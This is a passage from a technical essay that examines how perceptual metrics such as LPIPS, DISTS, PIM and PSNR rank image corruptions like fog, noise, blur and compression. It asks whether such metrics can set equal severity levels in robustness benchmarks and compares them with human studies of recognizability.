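A convolutional classifier processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, and at each position a list of numbers, called channels, that record how strongly various patterns are present there. In the early layers the patterns are edges and patches of colour, while later layers respond to larger and more complex shapes. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, turned these numbers into a distance in four steps:

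1. Run the clean and the degraded image through the same trained network and keep the outputs of several layers. AlexNet supplies five, and so does VGG, a deeper classifier.
2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its length (the square root of the sum of squares), so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and square the result.
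4. Add up the channels, average over the positions in each layer, and add up the layers.

Let $\hat{x}_{lpc}$ and $\hat{y}_{lpc}$ be the normalised values of channel $c$ at position $p$ in layer $l$, $N_l$ the number of positions, and $w_{lc}$ the weight. Then

$$d(x,y) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\sum_{c} w_{lc}^2\,(\hat{x}_{lpc}-\hat{y}_{lpc})^2$$

If all the weights are 1, each position contributes $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists, so the distance depends only on the relative sizes of the channels.

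The AlexNet version has 1,152 weights, one per channel. Zhang and colleagues fitted them while leaving the network unchanged, and kept them non-negative because a larger difference in a channel should never reduce the measured distance between two images. About half of the weights ended up at zero, including 80% in the first layer and 28% in the fifth. LPIPS therefore ignores most of the first layer's simple edge and colour detectors. Retraining the whole network on the same judgments improved its score on distortions like those in the training set, but lowered it on the outputs of real image-processing software.

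### Choosing the closer patch

The judgments come from an online task in which participants saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds. The full dataset, called BAPPS, includes a training set of 151,400 of these trios with two judgments each. Its ordinary distortions include changes in lightness and contrast, several kinds of noise, blur, warping, small shifts and JPEG compression, alone or in pairs. Others were generated by 96 small neural networks, and the dataset has no fog, snow or frost.

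To fit the weights, the software computed the LPIPS distance to each copy, and a small extra network used the two distances to predict the probability that people would choose one copy over the other. Training adjusted the weights to bring these predictions close to people's choices. Each choice compares two distortions of the same patch, so the task resembles condition (c), except that people judged similarity instead of recognizability. People did not compare distortions of different images, such as a dog and a car, and the fitting does not ensure that a distance of 0.4 means the same for both.

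*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues, 2020) compared LPIPS on separate test patches with the paper's own metric, PIM, and with multi-scale SSIM. Multi-scale SSIM repeats SSIM's comparisons on progressively smaller copies of the image. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each metric matched. The figures for human raters are from Zhang and colleagues and give how often one person would agree with another.

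| | Ordinary distortions | Distortions made by neural networks | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 80.8 | 84.4 | 73.9 |
| LPIPS, fitted weights | 75.3 | 83.5 | 69.5 |
| LPIPS, equal weights | 71.9 | 83.6 | 69.0 |
| PIM | 75.7 | 82.7 | 69.1 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 61.2 | 79.3 | 63.3 |

Guessing would score 50%. Overall, LPIPS improves on that by about four fifths as much as a human rater does, and multi-scale SSIM by a little over half as much. A metric can score higher than a human rater. If four out of five people prefer one copy, a metric that picks that copy scores 80% on that trio, while a person scores 68% on average.

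The gap is widest on the ordinary distortions, which are the closest to ImageNet-C's. Some of LPIPS's advantage there comes from training on the same distortion types, but even with equal weights it leads multi-scale SSIM by nearly 11 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the older metrics' poor performance to shifts and warps. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by moving the reference patches. With a two-pixel shift, multi-scale SSIM lost more than 7 points, while LPIPS lost only a fraction of a point. LPIPS is therefore more suitable than SSIM, at least for elastic transformation.

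The BAPPS judgments don't involve naming an object. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to focus people on low-level similarity rather than meaning, and a patch that small may show only fur. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses BAPPS to measure low-level perceptual similarity, and *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) also treats it as a low-level benchmark. A score of 69.5% means that LPIPS is fairly good at predicting which of two damaged patches looks closer to the original, but it doesn't measure when a viewer can no longer tell that the picture shows a dog.

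### Why fog scores low

When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the three metrics on ImageNet-C, LPIPS differed from the other two on fog and overall contrast changes. They confirmed the fog result by finding how much Gaussian noise would give the same score, and judged that LPIPS was not sensitive enough. To explain this, they speculate that a classifier's features should be largely unaffected by global changes in lighting, because such changes do not alter what the picture shows.

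The formula itself probably contributes too. Suppose two channels at some position have the values 3 and 4 in the clean image, and lower contrast halves both. Normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) into (0.6, 0.8), so with equal weights the distance is 0. If noise instead reduces the second value from 4 to 1, the normalised values become (0.95, 0.32) and the distance is 0.36. In a network's first layer, lower contrast does weaken every edge filter's response by the same factor, apart from a constant that each filter adds. Fitting the weights cannot undo this, because normalisation removes the common factor before the weights are applied.

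This is a fault if the scale is meant to measure appearance. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that even the lightest fog in ImageNet-C is obvious at a glance. Matching fog to noise by LPIPS would mean thickening the fog until it looked like a much bigger change than the noise.

They also observe that the foggy pictures remain recognizable, so a small distance is right for a scale of recognizability. The same is true of the overexposed grey dog. Human vision has a comparable bias, in that people are less sensitive to faint, broad variations in brightness than to somewhat finer ones, which reduces the influence of uneven lighting. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 image encoders on similar patterns. Many were also less sensitive to broad variations, which may mean that training had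 made them somewhat invariant to illumination.

However, AlexNet misclassifies most of ImageNet-C's foggy images, almost as many as it does under Gaussian noise. So a small LPIPS distance does not guarantee that even the network supplying the features will recognize the object, and it is even weaker evidence that people will. The merit is real only to the extent that LPIPS stays low while people can see the object and rises when the fog hides it. The patch task did not test this.

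### DISTS, PIM and DreamSim

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, also start from VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, but add the raw pixels as an extra layer. Over the whole image, their metric, DISTS, compares each channel's average value in the two images to capture texture and uses the covariance to capture structure. Both comparisons have the form of SSIM's terms, and DISTS subtracts their weighted average from 1. If every value halves, each comparison gives 0.8, just as halved contrast does in SSIM, so the DISTS distance is 0.2, whereas LPIPS would give 0.

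DISTS also differs from LPIPS in that Ding and colleagues trained it to reproduce the quality ratings in KADID-10k, which place 25 distortion types on one scale. Equal DISTS scores should therefore mean equal perceived quality across distortion types and photographs. This is a stronger requirement than LPIPS's training imposes, since LPIPS learned from choices between distorted versions of the same patch. DISTS was also trained to give a near-zero distance to two patches cut from the same texture. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all rate a JPEG-compressed picture of grass as better than a fresh crop of the same grass, while people and DISTS prefer the fresh crop. DISTS matches 68.9% of the choices in BAPPS without having trained on it, compared with 69.2% for the VGG version of LPIPS.

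PIM learns from video, without a classifier or human judgments. Bhardwaj and colleagues took pairs of neighbouring frames, a thirtieth of a second apart, from 40,000 YouTube clips. They trained small networks, working on the image at several scales, to keep the information that the two frames share and discard the rest. The distance between two images is the difference between the probability distributions that these networks assign to them. PIM nearly equals LPIPS on the patch choices. On a related test, in which people said whether two patches were the same, PIM scores 64.4, LPIPS 61.5 and multi-scale SSIM 52.5.

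PIM's training may make it less sensitive to sensor noise, because the network learns to keep only what persists between frames, and noise changes from one frame to the next while fog does not. This could explain part of the difference between PIM and LPIPS when fog is measured in units of noise, although multi-scale SSIM, which has no such training, agrees with PIM.

DreamSim (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) compares whole images instead of patches. It combines the features of three large vision models: DINO, which was trained on images alone, and CLIP and OpenCLIP, which were trained on images with captions. Fu and colleagues adjusted the models slightly to fit human choices on 20,019 trios of synthetic pictures. The pictures in each trio come from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category, but differ in attributes such as pose, layout and colour. DreamSim matches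 96.2% of the choices. That figure isn't comparable with LPIPS's 69.5%, because Fu and colleagues kept only trios on which at least six people voted unanimously.

DreamSim's training trios show intact pictures of a named category, so they contain no examples of an object disappearing into blur. DreamSim might still seem the closest of these metrics to measuring recognizability, because replacing the foreground of the pictures with noise changes its choices more than replacing the background does. But fitting people's judgments of these trios made the models agree less with people on THINGS, a dataset about which kinds of object belong together. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that people making quick similarity judgments go by appearance more than by category.

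### Tests with stripes and unfamiliar distortions

Rankings of photographs do not show which properties of vision a metric has captured. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 metrics on simple patterns for which vision scientists have human measurements. One test covers detecting faint stripes on plain grey. Two cover masking, which makes light grain harder to see on leaves than on clear sky. A fourth covers how much contrast fine and coarse stripes need to look equally strong. In the first three columns a perfect score is 1, and in the last column lower is better.

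| Metric | Detection | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise | Error in matching contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, brightness only | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

LPIPS does very well on masking, although it was not trained on such data. It is worse than plain PSNR at detection and at matching contrast. Contrast matching, the last column, probably matters most for severe corruptions, since most of ImageNet-C's damage is far above the threshold of visibility. Near that threshold, people see medium stripes more easily than very fine or very coarse ones. At high contrast, stripes of equal contrast look about equally strong whatever their width. None of the 34 metrics reproduced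 this change. A common scale has to weigh coarse damage such as fog against fine damage such as noise, so this error would directly affect which severity settings are matched.

*Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) comes closer to testing condition (b), though for perceived quality. It takes distortions from KADID-10k that people found about equally bad and compares their scores across categories. PSNR, SSIM, multi-scale SSIM and several deep metrics vary strongly with the category. LPIPS scores also spread out more as distortions get stronger, which makes the upper severity levels harder to match. The paper promotes a rival metric, which it reports to be steadier, but variation between categories is the weakness that matters for a common scale.

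LPIPS also performs poorly on some distortions that its training did not cover. On TID2013, which includes many such distortions, Ding and colleagues report a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.670 for the VGG version of LPIPS, compared with 0.687 for PSNR and 0.830 for DISTS, which was not trained on TID2013 either. Zhang and colleagues had tried several image sizes on the same pictures and found that AlexNet's unweighted features came close to the best metric. A benchmark that uses LPIPS to match corruption severities therefore has to state the network, the weights and the image size, much as one that uses SSIM has to state the window.

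### Grading classifiers with a classifier's features

Using LPIPS to set severity levels is circular because one classifier's features then determine how hard the test is for other classifiers. Suppose that at settings people find equally hard, model A has error rates of 60% under noise and 40% under blur, while model B has 40% and 60%, so both average 50%. If the settings are instead matched using a metric built on A's features, and we assume that the feature distance follows A's errors and that errors grow in proportion to the corruption's strength, matching weakens the noise by a sixth and strengthens the blur by a quarter. A's error rate is then 50% on both, while B's are 33% and 75%, an average of 54%, so A ranks ahead of B. Dividing by A's error rates, as mCE does with AlexNet's, would put B at the same disadvantage of about 8%.

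The bias can work against the model that supplies the features. AlexNet's errors under fog are high while its LPIPS distances are low, so matching by LPIPS would require thick fog, in which AlexNet would do badly. The direction of the bias depends on how closely feature distance follows error for each corruption type.

The risk that a metric contains the same network it is used to test is a bigger concern for DreamSim than for LPIPS, because DreamSim contains CLIP and DINO, which researchers now routinely test on corrupted images. LPIPS uses older networks, such as AlexNet and VGG, but newer classifiers would not obviously be better replacements. Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that among modern networks, higher ImageNet accuracy goes with worse agreement with human similarity judgments.

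Shared training data is harder to avoid. Many of the models tested on ImageNet-C were trained on ImageNet, as were the networks inside LPIPS and DISTS, so the models and these networks may have learned to ignore some of the same changes. This may have little effect on the ranking when all the models compared were trained on ImageNet, but it could matter much more when an ImageNet classifier is compared with people or with a model trained on captioned web images. It could also distort claims about which corruption type is hardest.

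The choice of metric affects comparisons within one corruption type less than it affects averages across types. Two models that classify the same blurred photographs can be compared fairly however the builder chose the strength of the blur, although their ranking could change at another strength. In an average across types, the metric determines how severe each type is relative to the others.

*ML-CLIPSim* (2026) is a metric trained on the preferences of machine vision models instead of people's. It predicts those preferences better than LPIPS, DISTS or PSNR does. If it were used as a severity scale, different corruptions at the same level would tend to do similar damage to machine vision models, which would hide some of the weaknesses that a robustness benchmark is meant to find.

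A benchmark builder can reduce the circularity by using features from a network that was not trained to classify images. Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles matched 68.1% of human choices, close to the 68.9% for AlexNet's unweighted features. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether a similarity metric needs deep features at all. PIM is another candidate. Rebuilding the severity levels with one of these alternatives and re-evaluating the same models would show how much their ranking depends on the features used to build the scale.

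## What the metrics say about noise, blur, fog and compression at each level

At ImageNet-C's settings, PSNR and LPIPS both put the five severity levels of most corruption types in the right order, but they rank the types against each other very differently.

### Average scores on 5,000 photographs

The evidence comes from *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, by Stefan Becker and three colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, tests object detectors, networks that draw a labelled box around each object in a picture. It applies 59 corruptions, one at a time, to the 5,000 validation photographs of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Nineteen of the corruptions come from ImageNet-C (its 15 types and four extra ones), 24 come from image quality research, and 16 imitate faults in real cameras. Every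 corruption keeps its original five settings. For each setting, Becker and colleagues score every corrupted photograph against its original and average the scores.

Five of the ImageNet-C rows follow. Each cell gives the mean PSNR in decibels and then the mean LPIPS distance.

| Corruption type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 / 0.329 | 19.0 / 0.419 | 15.8 / 0.513 | 13.1 / 0.595 | 10.6 / 0.664 |
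| Defocus blur | 24.6 / 0.276 | 23.6 / 0.340 | 22.2 / 0.428 | 21.4 / 0.489 | 20.7 / 0.534 |
| Fog | 13.9 / 0.206 | 12.9 / 0.255 | 12.3 / 0.311 | 12.2 / 0.340 | 11.8 / 0.404 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 / 0.215 | 27.2 / 0.258 | 26.7 / 0.286 | 25.5 / 0.354 | 24.4 / 0.416 |
| Brightness | 21.7 / 0.042 | 16.0 / 0.095 | 12.9 / 0.153 | 10.8 / 0.209 | 9.4 / 0.263 |

The five corruption types clearly differ in severity at level 3 by both PSNR and LPIPS, but the rankings differ between the two metrics. By PSNR, fog is the most severe, followed closely by brightness. By LPIPS, noise is the most severe and brightness is by far the mildest.

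The spacing between levels also depends on the metric. PSNR falls by only 2.2 dB between fog levels 1 and 5, which is less than it falls between noise levels 1 and 2. LPIPS changes about twice as much across those five fog levels as it does between the first two noise levels.

These scores are for ImageNet-C's corruptions applied to COCO photographs, which are typically 640 pixels on the longer side. The blur radius is fixed in pixels, so the scores would be somewhat different on ImageNet-C's own images. The PSNR values for noise match those calculated earlier from the formula, allowing for clipping.

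Becker and colleagues also list 1 − SSIM for every setting, but the values for the ImageNet-C corruptions are hard to believe. The strongest Gaussian noise is listed at 0.067, an SSIM of 0.93. With that much squared error, the single-window formula gives about 0.48 even where the photograph has a high variance of 0.04, and far less on smooth sky. In the paper's table for the image quality corruptions, white noise at 20.5 dB has an SSIM of only 0.59, with about a tenth of the squared error of that Gaussian noise. Stronger noise should not score higher, so the two values can't come from the same calculation.

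The LPIPS values also agree closely between the two tables. Interpolating between the first two noise levels above gives an LPIPS of 0.378 at 20.5 dB, and the other table has 0.380. The SSIM column may come from heavily shrunken images, though this is only a guess. Shrinking a photograph to a quarter of its width would cut the noise variance to a sixteenth and raise the single-window score to 0.94, but fog and brightness would remain as damaging as before. This would fit the column, which gives fog and brightness much higher values than noise. PSNR and LPIPS are the safer columns to use.

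### Equal LPIPS with 18 times the squared error

Suppose a benchmark builder wants one level at which noise, blur, fog and compression are equally severe, and uses LPIPS to choose it. Four of the existing settings already come close:

| Setting | LPIPS | PSNR | Mean squared error, on a 0–1 pixel scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, level 2 | 0.419 | 19.0 dB | 0.0125 |
| Defocus blur, level 3 | 0.428 | 22.2 dB | 0.0060 |
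| Fog, level 5 | 0.404 | 11.8 dB | 0.0663 |
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 0.416 | 24.4 dB | 0.0037 |

The LPIPS distances differ by 0.024 at most, but fog has 18 times the squared error of JPEG compression. (Averaging PSNR over photographs gives the geometric mean of the squared errors, so one ruined photograph doesn't dominate these figures.)

Matching severities by PSNR would produce a very different suite. To match noise at level 2, fog would need less than a third of its squared error at level 1, so it would have to be thinner than any fog in ImageNet-C. Under LPIPS, the same noise matches the thickest fog. To match that noise under PSNR, JPEG compression would have to be stronger than ImageNet-C's level 5, with a quality setting below 7.

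PSNR and LPIPS rank some pairs of corruptions in opposite order. The mildest fog has a PSNR of 13.9 dB, much worse than the 20.7 dB of the strongest defocus blur, but its LPIPS distance is 0.206, lower than the 0.276 of even the mildest defocus blur. Brightness changes rank even more. Of all 95 settings in the ImageNet-C family, only the heaviest snow has a lower PSNR than level 5 brightness, yet level 5 brightness has a smaller LPIPS distance than the lightest Gaussian noise.

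In each of the five rows above, the metrics put the levels in the same order. But across all 25 cells, the Spearman correlation between the damage rankings by PSNR and by LPIPS is only 0.06. Leaving out brightness raises it to 0.37. Both metrics therefore meet condition (a) on all five types, but they can't both meet condition (b).

Noise at level 1 and defocus blur at level 3 both have a PSNR of about 22.3 dB, but the blur has a larger LPIPS distance from the original, at 0.428 against 0.329. The University of Cambridge's *Estimating quality degradation due to standard distortions*, which compares metrics on test images, notes that noisy images look better than blurry ones at the same PSNR. This is limited outside evidence for preferring LPIPS to PSNR for noise and blur, but only as a measure of perceived quality.

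Neither LPIPS nor PSNR can place all five corruption types at the same severity level without new corruption settings. The LPIPS distance for noise starts at 0.329, while brightness never exceeds 0.263. The four types other than brightness overlap between 0.329 and 0.404. On PSNR, even JPEG compression and noise don't overlap, because the harshest compression still scores 2 dB higher than the lightest noise. Gentler noise, harsher compression or a larger brightness shift could fill these gaps, but the test conditions would then be quite unlike those of the original benchmark.

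### Levels that get milder

Condition (a), that the score worsens steadily as the setting gets harsher, fails for some of ImageNet-C's corruption types. Six of the 19 break the order on at least one metric:

| Corruption type | PSNR, levels 1 to 5 | LPIPS, levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic transformation | 14.4, 12.8, 18.7, 18.6, 18.2 | 0.424, 0.511, 0.207, 0.332, 0.404 |
| Saturate | 22.9, 20.8, 22.9, 15.5, 12.7 | 0.112, 0.187, 0.083, 0.256, 0.337 |
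| Frost | 12.4, 10.6, 9.7, 10.3, 9.8 | 0.248, 0.342, 0.394, 0.403, 0.434 |
| Frosted glass blur | 23.5, 23.7, 20.9, 21.3, 20.8 | 0.249, 0.309, 0.418, 0.441, 0.491 |
| Zoom blur | 19.1, 18.1, 17.8, 17.2, 16.9 | 0.395, 0.444, 0.431, 0.458, 0.449 |
| Snow | 15.3, 11.3, 11.2, 9.6, 8.5 | 0.272, 0.409, 0.398, 0.457, 0.487 |

For elastic transformation and saturate, the level number doesn't describe increasing damage on either metric, because both corruptions switch to a different kind of damage after level 2. When elastic transformation changes from broad warps to fine jitter, its LPIPS distance drops by more than half.

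The other four corruptions break the order on only one metric. With frosted glass blur, PSNR improves slightly at levels 2 and 4, the two levels where the number of passes falls, but LPIPS worsens throughout. Frost also breaks the order only in PSNR, while zoom blur and snow break it only in LPIPS. The LPIPS reversals for zoom blur and snow are small, about 0.01, but probably not sampling error. Even if scores for single photographs had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 5,000 photographs would have a standard error of only about 0.0014.

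If a metric rises and then falls as the level increases, or the reverse, more than one setting can have the same score. Elastic transformation has an LPIPS distance of 0.424 at level 1, which is a broad warp, and 0.404 at level 5, which is a fine jitter. Someone aiming for about 0.41 could choose either, although the broad warp has more than twice the squared error. The broad warp might bend a dog out of shape while the fine jitter roughens its outline, but their LPIPS scores are too similar to guide the choice.

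### Damage in units of Gaussian noise

Decibels and LPIPS distances are on different scales, so it is hard to see how much two metrics disagree. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who developed PIM, therefore expressed every corruption in ImageNet-C as an amount of Gaussian noise. For a given metric, they looked for the amount of noise that would give the clean images the same score as the corruption.

Their main text describes a match for each image, but the appendix procedure uses averages. They added noise to the clean images at 40 strengths, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.60, and computed the average score at each strength. A corruption's equivalent noise was the strength whose average score was closest to the corruption's own. As a check, they compared ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images with their added noise, and the scores matched for every metric. They also included two corruptions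 of their own, a sideways shift and a plain zoom, which is distinct from ImageNet-C's zoom blur.

Multi-scale SSIM equates a given zoom with more noise than LPIPS or PIM does, so a builder who used it to match zoom to noise would choose a gentler zoom. It also differs from the other two metrics on shifts and elastic transformation. On fog, LPIPS differs from the other two because of its low sensitivity, described in the previous section.

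The same idea, applied to the COCO averages, gives the amount of noise equivalent to each corruption at level 5. These amounts are interpolated between the five noise settings, except the one for JPEG compression, which falls outside their range and is calculated from the PSNR formula.

| Corruption at level 5 | Noise with equal PSNR (standard deviation) | Noise with equal LPIPS (standard deviation) |
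|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| JPEG compression | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | Above 0.38 | Below 0.08 |

The thickest fog is equivalent to noise between levels 4 and 5 by PSNR, but to noise just below level 2 by LPIPS. The two metrics also differ by about a factor of two for blur and compression, but there LPIPS gives the higher severity. Brightness is worse than the strongest noise by PSNR and better than the lightest noise by LPIPS.

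Noise is a convenient unit, but the results depend on how strongly a metric reacts to it. If the reaction is strong, a small amount of noise matches any other corruption, and everything else looks mild. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared two versions of LPIPS and found that fitting the weights to human choices lowered the equivalent noise for all but three of the corruptions. The fitted version may have become more sensitive to noise or less sensitive to everything else, and the experiment can't show which. Sensitivity to noise wouldn't explain LPIPS's low figures for fog, though, because it would lower the figures for zoom and blur as well.

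The average score may also describe very few images. A shift of just two pixels lowers multi-scale SSIM to 0 for many images but not for others, so the scores form two separate groups. Noise that matches the average would then be too weak for one group and too strong for the other, which condition (c) is meant to exclude. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the results are not necessarily conclusive and suggest further tests, including Wang and Simoncelli's maximum differentiation method.

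### The same corruption from two sources

Metrics work better for converting between the levels of two versions of the same corruption. COCO-Degradation has two Gaussian blurs, one from ImageNet-C's extra types and one from the image quality family. The image quality version does nothing at level 1. At level 3 it has a PSNR of 27.4 dB and an LPIPS of 0.161, almost the same as ImageNet-C's blur at level 1 (27.5 dB and 0.171). At level 4 (24.2 dB and 0.300) it is close to ImageNet-C's level 2 (24.3 dB and 0.316). PSNR and LPIPS give the same conversion, which is probably a good one because both versions are plain blurs.

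Fog is harder to place on a common scale. The PSNR of the camera-fault family's fog falls from 13.0 dB at level 1 to 10.1 dB at level 3, then rises to 10.7 dB at level 5, while its LPIPS distance climbs from 0.155 to 0.690 over the same levels. At the PSNR of ImageNet-C's thickest fog, this version would have an LPIPS distance of about 0.24, compared with 0.404 for ImageNet-C's. Two fog programs can therefore need different severity conversions under different metrics.

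Becker and colleagues include a calibration tool in their software. It measures a corruption's five levels on sample images (50 in the example code), defines reference levels on the metric's scale, and selects the original setting nearest to the requested reference level. The match can be rough because there are only five settings. For example, if the requested LPIPS distance for noise is 0.37, the closest available settings have distances of 0.329 and 0.419. The tool can also extend the scale beyond level 5 in equal steps, but it usually still returns an image at the strongest original setting.

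### Detector results and what the scores leave out

Becker and colleagues use YOLOv10-m as their main detector and test it on every corruption at every level. They measure the drop in mean average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds the right objects and draws boxes that overlap well with the correct ones. They also test YOLOv9-m, YOLO11-m and RT-DETR-l to check whether the pattern depends on the network.

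At the same level number, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally hurt YOLOv10-m more than those from image quality research. According to Becker and colleagues, this is because robustness researchers want to disrupt the cues that a network relies on, whereas quality researchers want a range of visible defects, many of which leave the objects intact. The camera faults differ from both, causing some abrupt failures that the usual synthetic corruptions don't produce.

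The explanation is plausible, but the measurements for the quality family make the comparison doubtful. According to the scores in the paper's first version, five of the family's 24 corruptions, including impulse noise and colour shift, leave the photographs unchanged at all five levels. JPEG compression has a PSNR of 4.9 dB at level 1 and 0.5 dB at level 5. Even replacing a photograph with plain mid-grey gives at least 6.0 dB, so ordinary compression can't explain these scores. Linear contrast change scores about 0.9 dB at levels 1, 2 and 4, but 37.4 dB at level 3. These look like software faults, perhaps from a mismatch in pixel ranges. If the detector was tested on the same images, its average result for this family combines corruptions that leave the picture unchanged with others that destroy it.

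Elastic transformation has a separate problem because the software warps the image without moving the ground-truth boxes. A detector that locates a warped object perfectly can still score lower if its box no longer matches the ground-truth box. Becker and colleagues warn that the measured drop combines visual damage with this mismatch.

The paper describes the scores as "descriptive rather than predictive", meaning that they measure how far an image differs from its original, not how difficult the task is. It discusses the drops in detector performance alongside the scores but does not calculate how well the scores predict the drops.

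As a rough test with a classifier, the next table compares AlexNet's error rates on ImageNet-C with the COCO scores, averaged over the five levels, for six corruption types. The two datasets contain different photographs, so small differences mean little.

| Corruption type | Mean PSNR | Mean LPIPS | AlexNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 16.2 dB | 0.50 | 88.6% |
| Snow | 11.2 dB | 0.40 | 86.7% |
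| Contrast | 14.6 dB | 0.37 | 85.3% |
| Fog | 12.6 dB | 0.30 | 81.9% |
| JPEG compression | 26.4 dB | 0.31 | 60.7% |
| Brightness | 14.2 dB | 0.15 | 56.5% |

PSNR predicts AlexNet's errors poorly across corruption types. Contrast and brightness changes have nearly the same mean PSNR, but AlexNet's error rate is 29 percentage points higher under reduced contrast. LPIPS puts the six types in almost the same order as AlexNet's errors, which is perhaps unsurprising because LPIPS is computed from a classifier's features. But matching the order is not enough for a common scale. Fog and JPEG compression have practically equal LPIPS distances, yet AlexNet misclassifies 82% of the foggy images and 61% of the compressed ones.

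## Image quality and object recognizability in human studies

PSNR and LPIPS disagree about which fog is as severe as which noise, and neither score shows which of the two hides the object more often. Only people trying to name the object can show that. The argument for using a quality metric as the scale anyway has three steps:

1. The metric predicts perceived quality.
2. Perceived quality predicts recognizability.
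3. Therefore, two corrupted images with equal scores are equally recognizable.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises hold on average. Suppose the metric has a correlation of $a$ with perceived quality, and perceived quality has a correlation of $b$ with recognizability. The correlation between the metric and recognizability can then be as low as

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If a metric has a correlation of 0.9 with perceived quality, and quality has a correlation of 0.9 with recognizability, the correlation between the metric and recognizability could still be as low as 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, it could be slightly below 0. This is because the metric may capture the aspects of quality that matter least for recognition. Both correlations are also weaker across corruption types than within one.

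### One unusual distortion

Within a single corruption type, the first premise is almost trivial, since adding noise lowers PSNR and makes a picture look worse. Comparing types is harder, which may be one reason SSIM agrees less well with human ratings on TID2013's 24 distortion types than on LIVE's five.

Rouse, Hemami and colleagues (2011) found in *Estimating the usefulness of distorted natural images using an image contour degradation* that a single unusual distortion type can have a large effect. They made 243 distorted versions of nine greyscale photographs, each showing one or two main objects or a person doing something such as skiing. Two of the five distortion types were JPEG and JPEG 2000 compression. A third replaced each block of 8×8 pixels with its average, and a fourth smoothed away texture while keeping edges. The fifth combined this smoothing with a high-pass filter, which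 removes broad changes in brightness and leaves mainly outlines. Twenty-five people rated every picture on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent".

The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60 for PSNR, 0.71 for multi-scale SSIM, 0.87 for SSIM and 0.93 for VIF. The first three correlations rose when Rouse and colleagues left out the high-pass-filtered pictures, whose quality those metrics had badly underestimated.

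PSNR underrates such pictures because coarse patterns hold most of the variance in natural photographs. A pattern with $f$ cycles across the picture has an amplitude roughly proportional to $f^{-1.2}$, and the number of such patterns grows in proportion to $f$, so the variance at each frequency is roughly proportional to $f \times f^{-2.4} = f^{-1.4}$. In a picture 512 pixels wide, where $f$ runs from 1 to 256, patterns coarser than 8 cycles hold about 63% of the variance. A filter that removes them leaves a dog's outline and much of its fur. A blur with the same squared error, and therefore the same PSNR, would have to remove everything finer than about 2.7 cycles, leaving a few smudges.

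ImageNet-C has no high-pass filter, but its fog corruption also changes images mainly at coarse scales, which probably contributes to the fog's very low PSNR.

### Useful pictures of middling quality

To test the second premise, Rouse and colleagues also measured how useful each distorted picture was as a substitute for its original. They showed people two differently distorted versions of a photograph and asked, "Which image tells you more about the content?" Over four sessions, 82 people took part, 40 in the first and between 11 and 20 in each of the others.

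The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into scores, gives each picture a value $u$ so that the probability of choosing picture $i$ over picture $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}$$

Rouse and colleagues did not ask participants to compare two strengths of the same distortion, because they assumed the milder one would almost always be judged more useful. Their scores therefore can't show whether usefulness rises steadily as a distortion gets milder.

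A separate experiment found the recognition threshold, the heaviest distortion at which people still grasp the basic content. Forty-six people typed descriptions of pictures that became gradually clearer. Three readers, who could see the originals, then picked the first description that showed the writer had recognized the picture. This experiment covered JPEG 2000 compression, texture smoothing with the high-pass filter, and texture smoothing without it. Rouse and colleagues rescaled each photograph's usefulness scores so that its recognition threshold was 0 and a copy visually indistinguishable from the original was 100.

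The three types reached the recognition threshold at statistically indistinguishable usefulness scores, which is the kind of agreement that condition (b), equal recognizability at equal score, requires of a metric. This suggests that people's choices about usefulness can put different distortions on one scale, at least near the threshold. However, with only about a dozen writers per sequence, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

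Perceived quality predicted usefulness well overall but much less well in the middle of the quality scale. The table leaves out 80 pictures with usefulness scores below −15, which were clearly unrecognizable. Its last column gives the root-mean-square error, in usefulness points, of the curve Rouse and colleagues fitted to predict usefulness from quality.

| Perceived quality, from 1 to 5 | Pictures | Rank correlation with usefulness | Error |
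|---|---|---|---|
| All | 163 | 0.92 | 14.2 |
| Low, below 2.25 | 72 | 0.79 | 12.4 |
| Medium, 2.25 to 3.75 | 63 | 0.63 | 17.3 |
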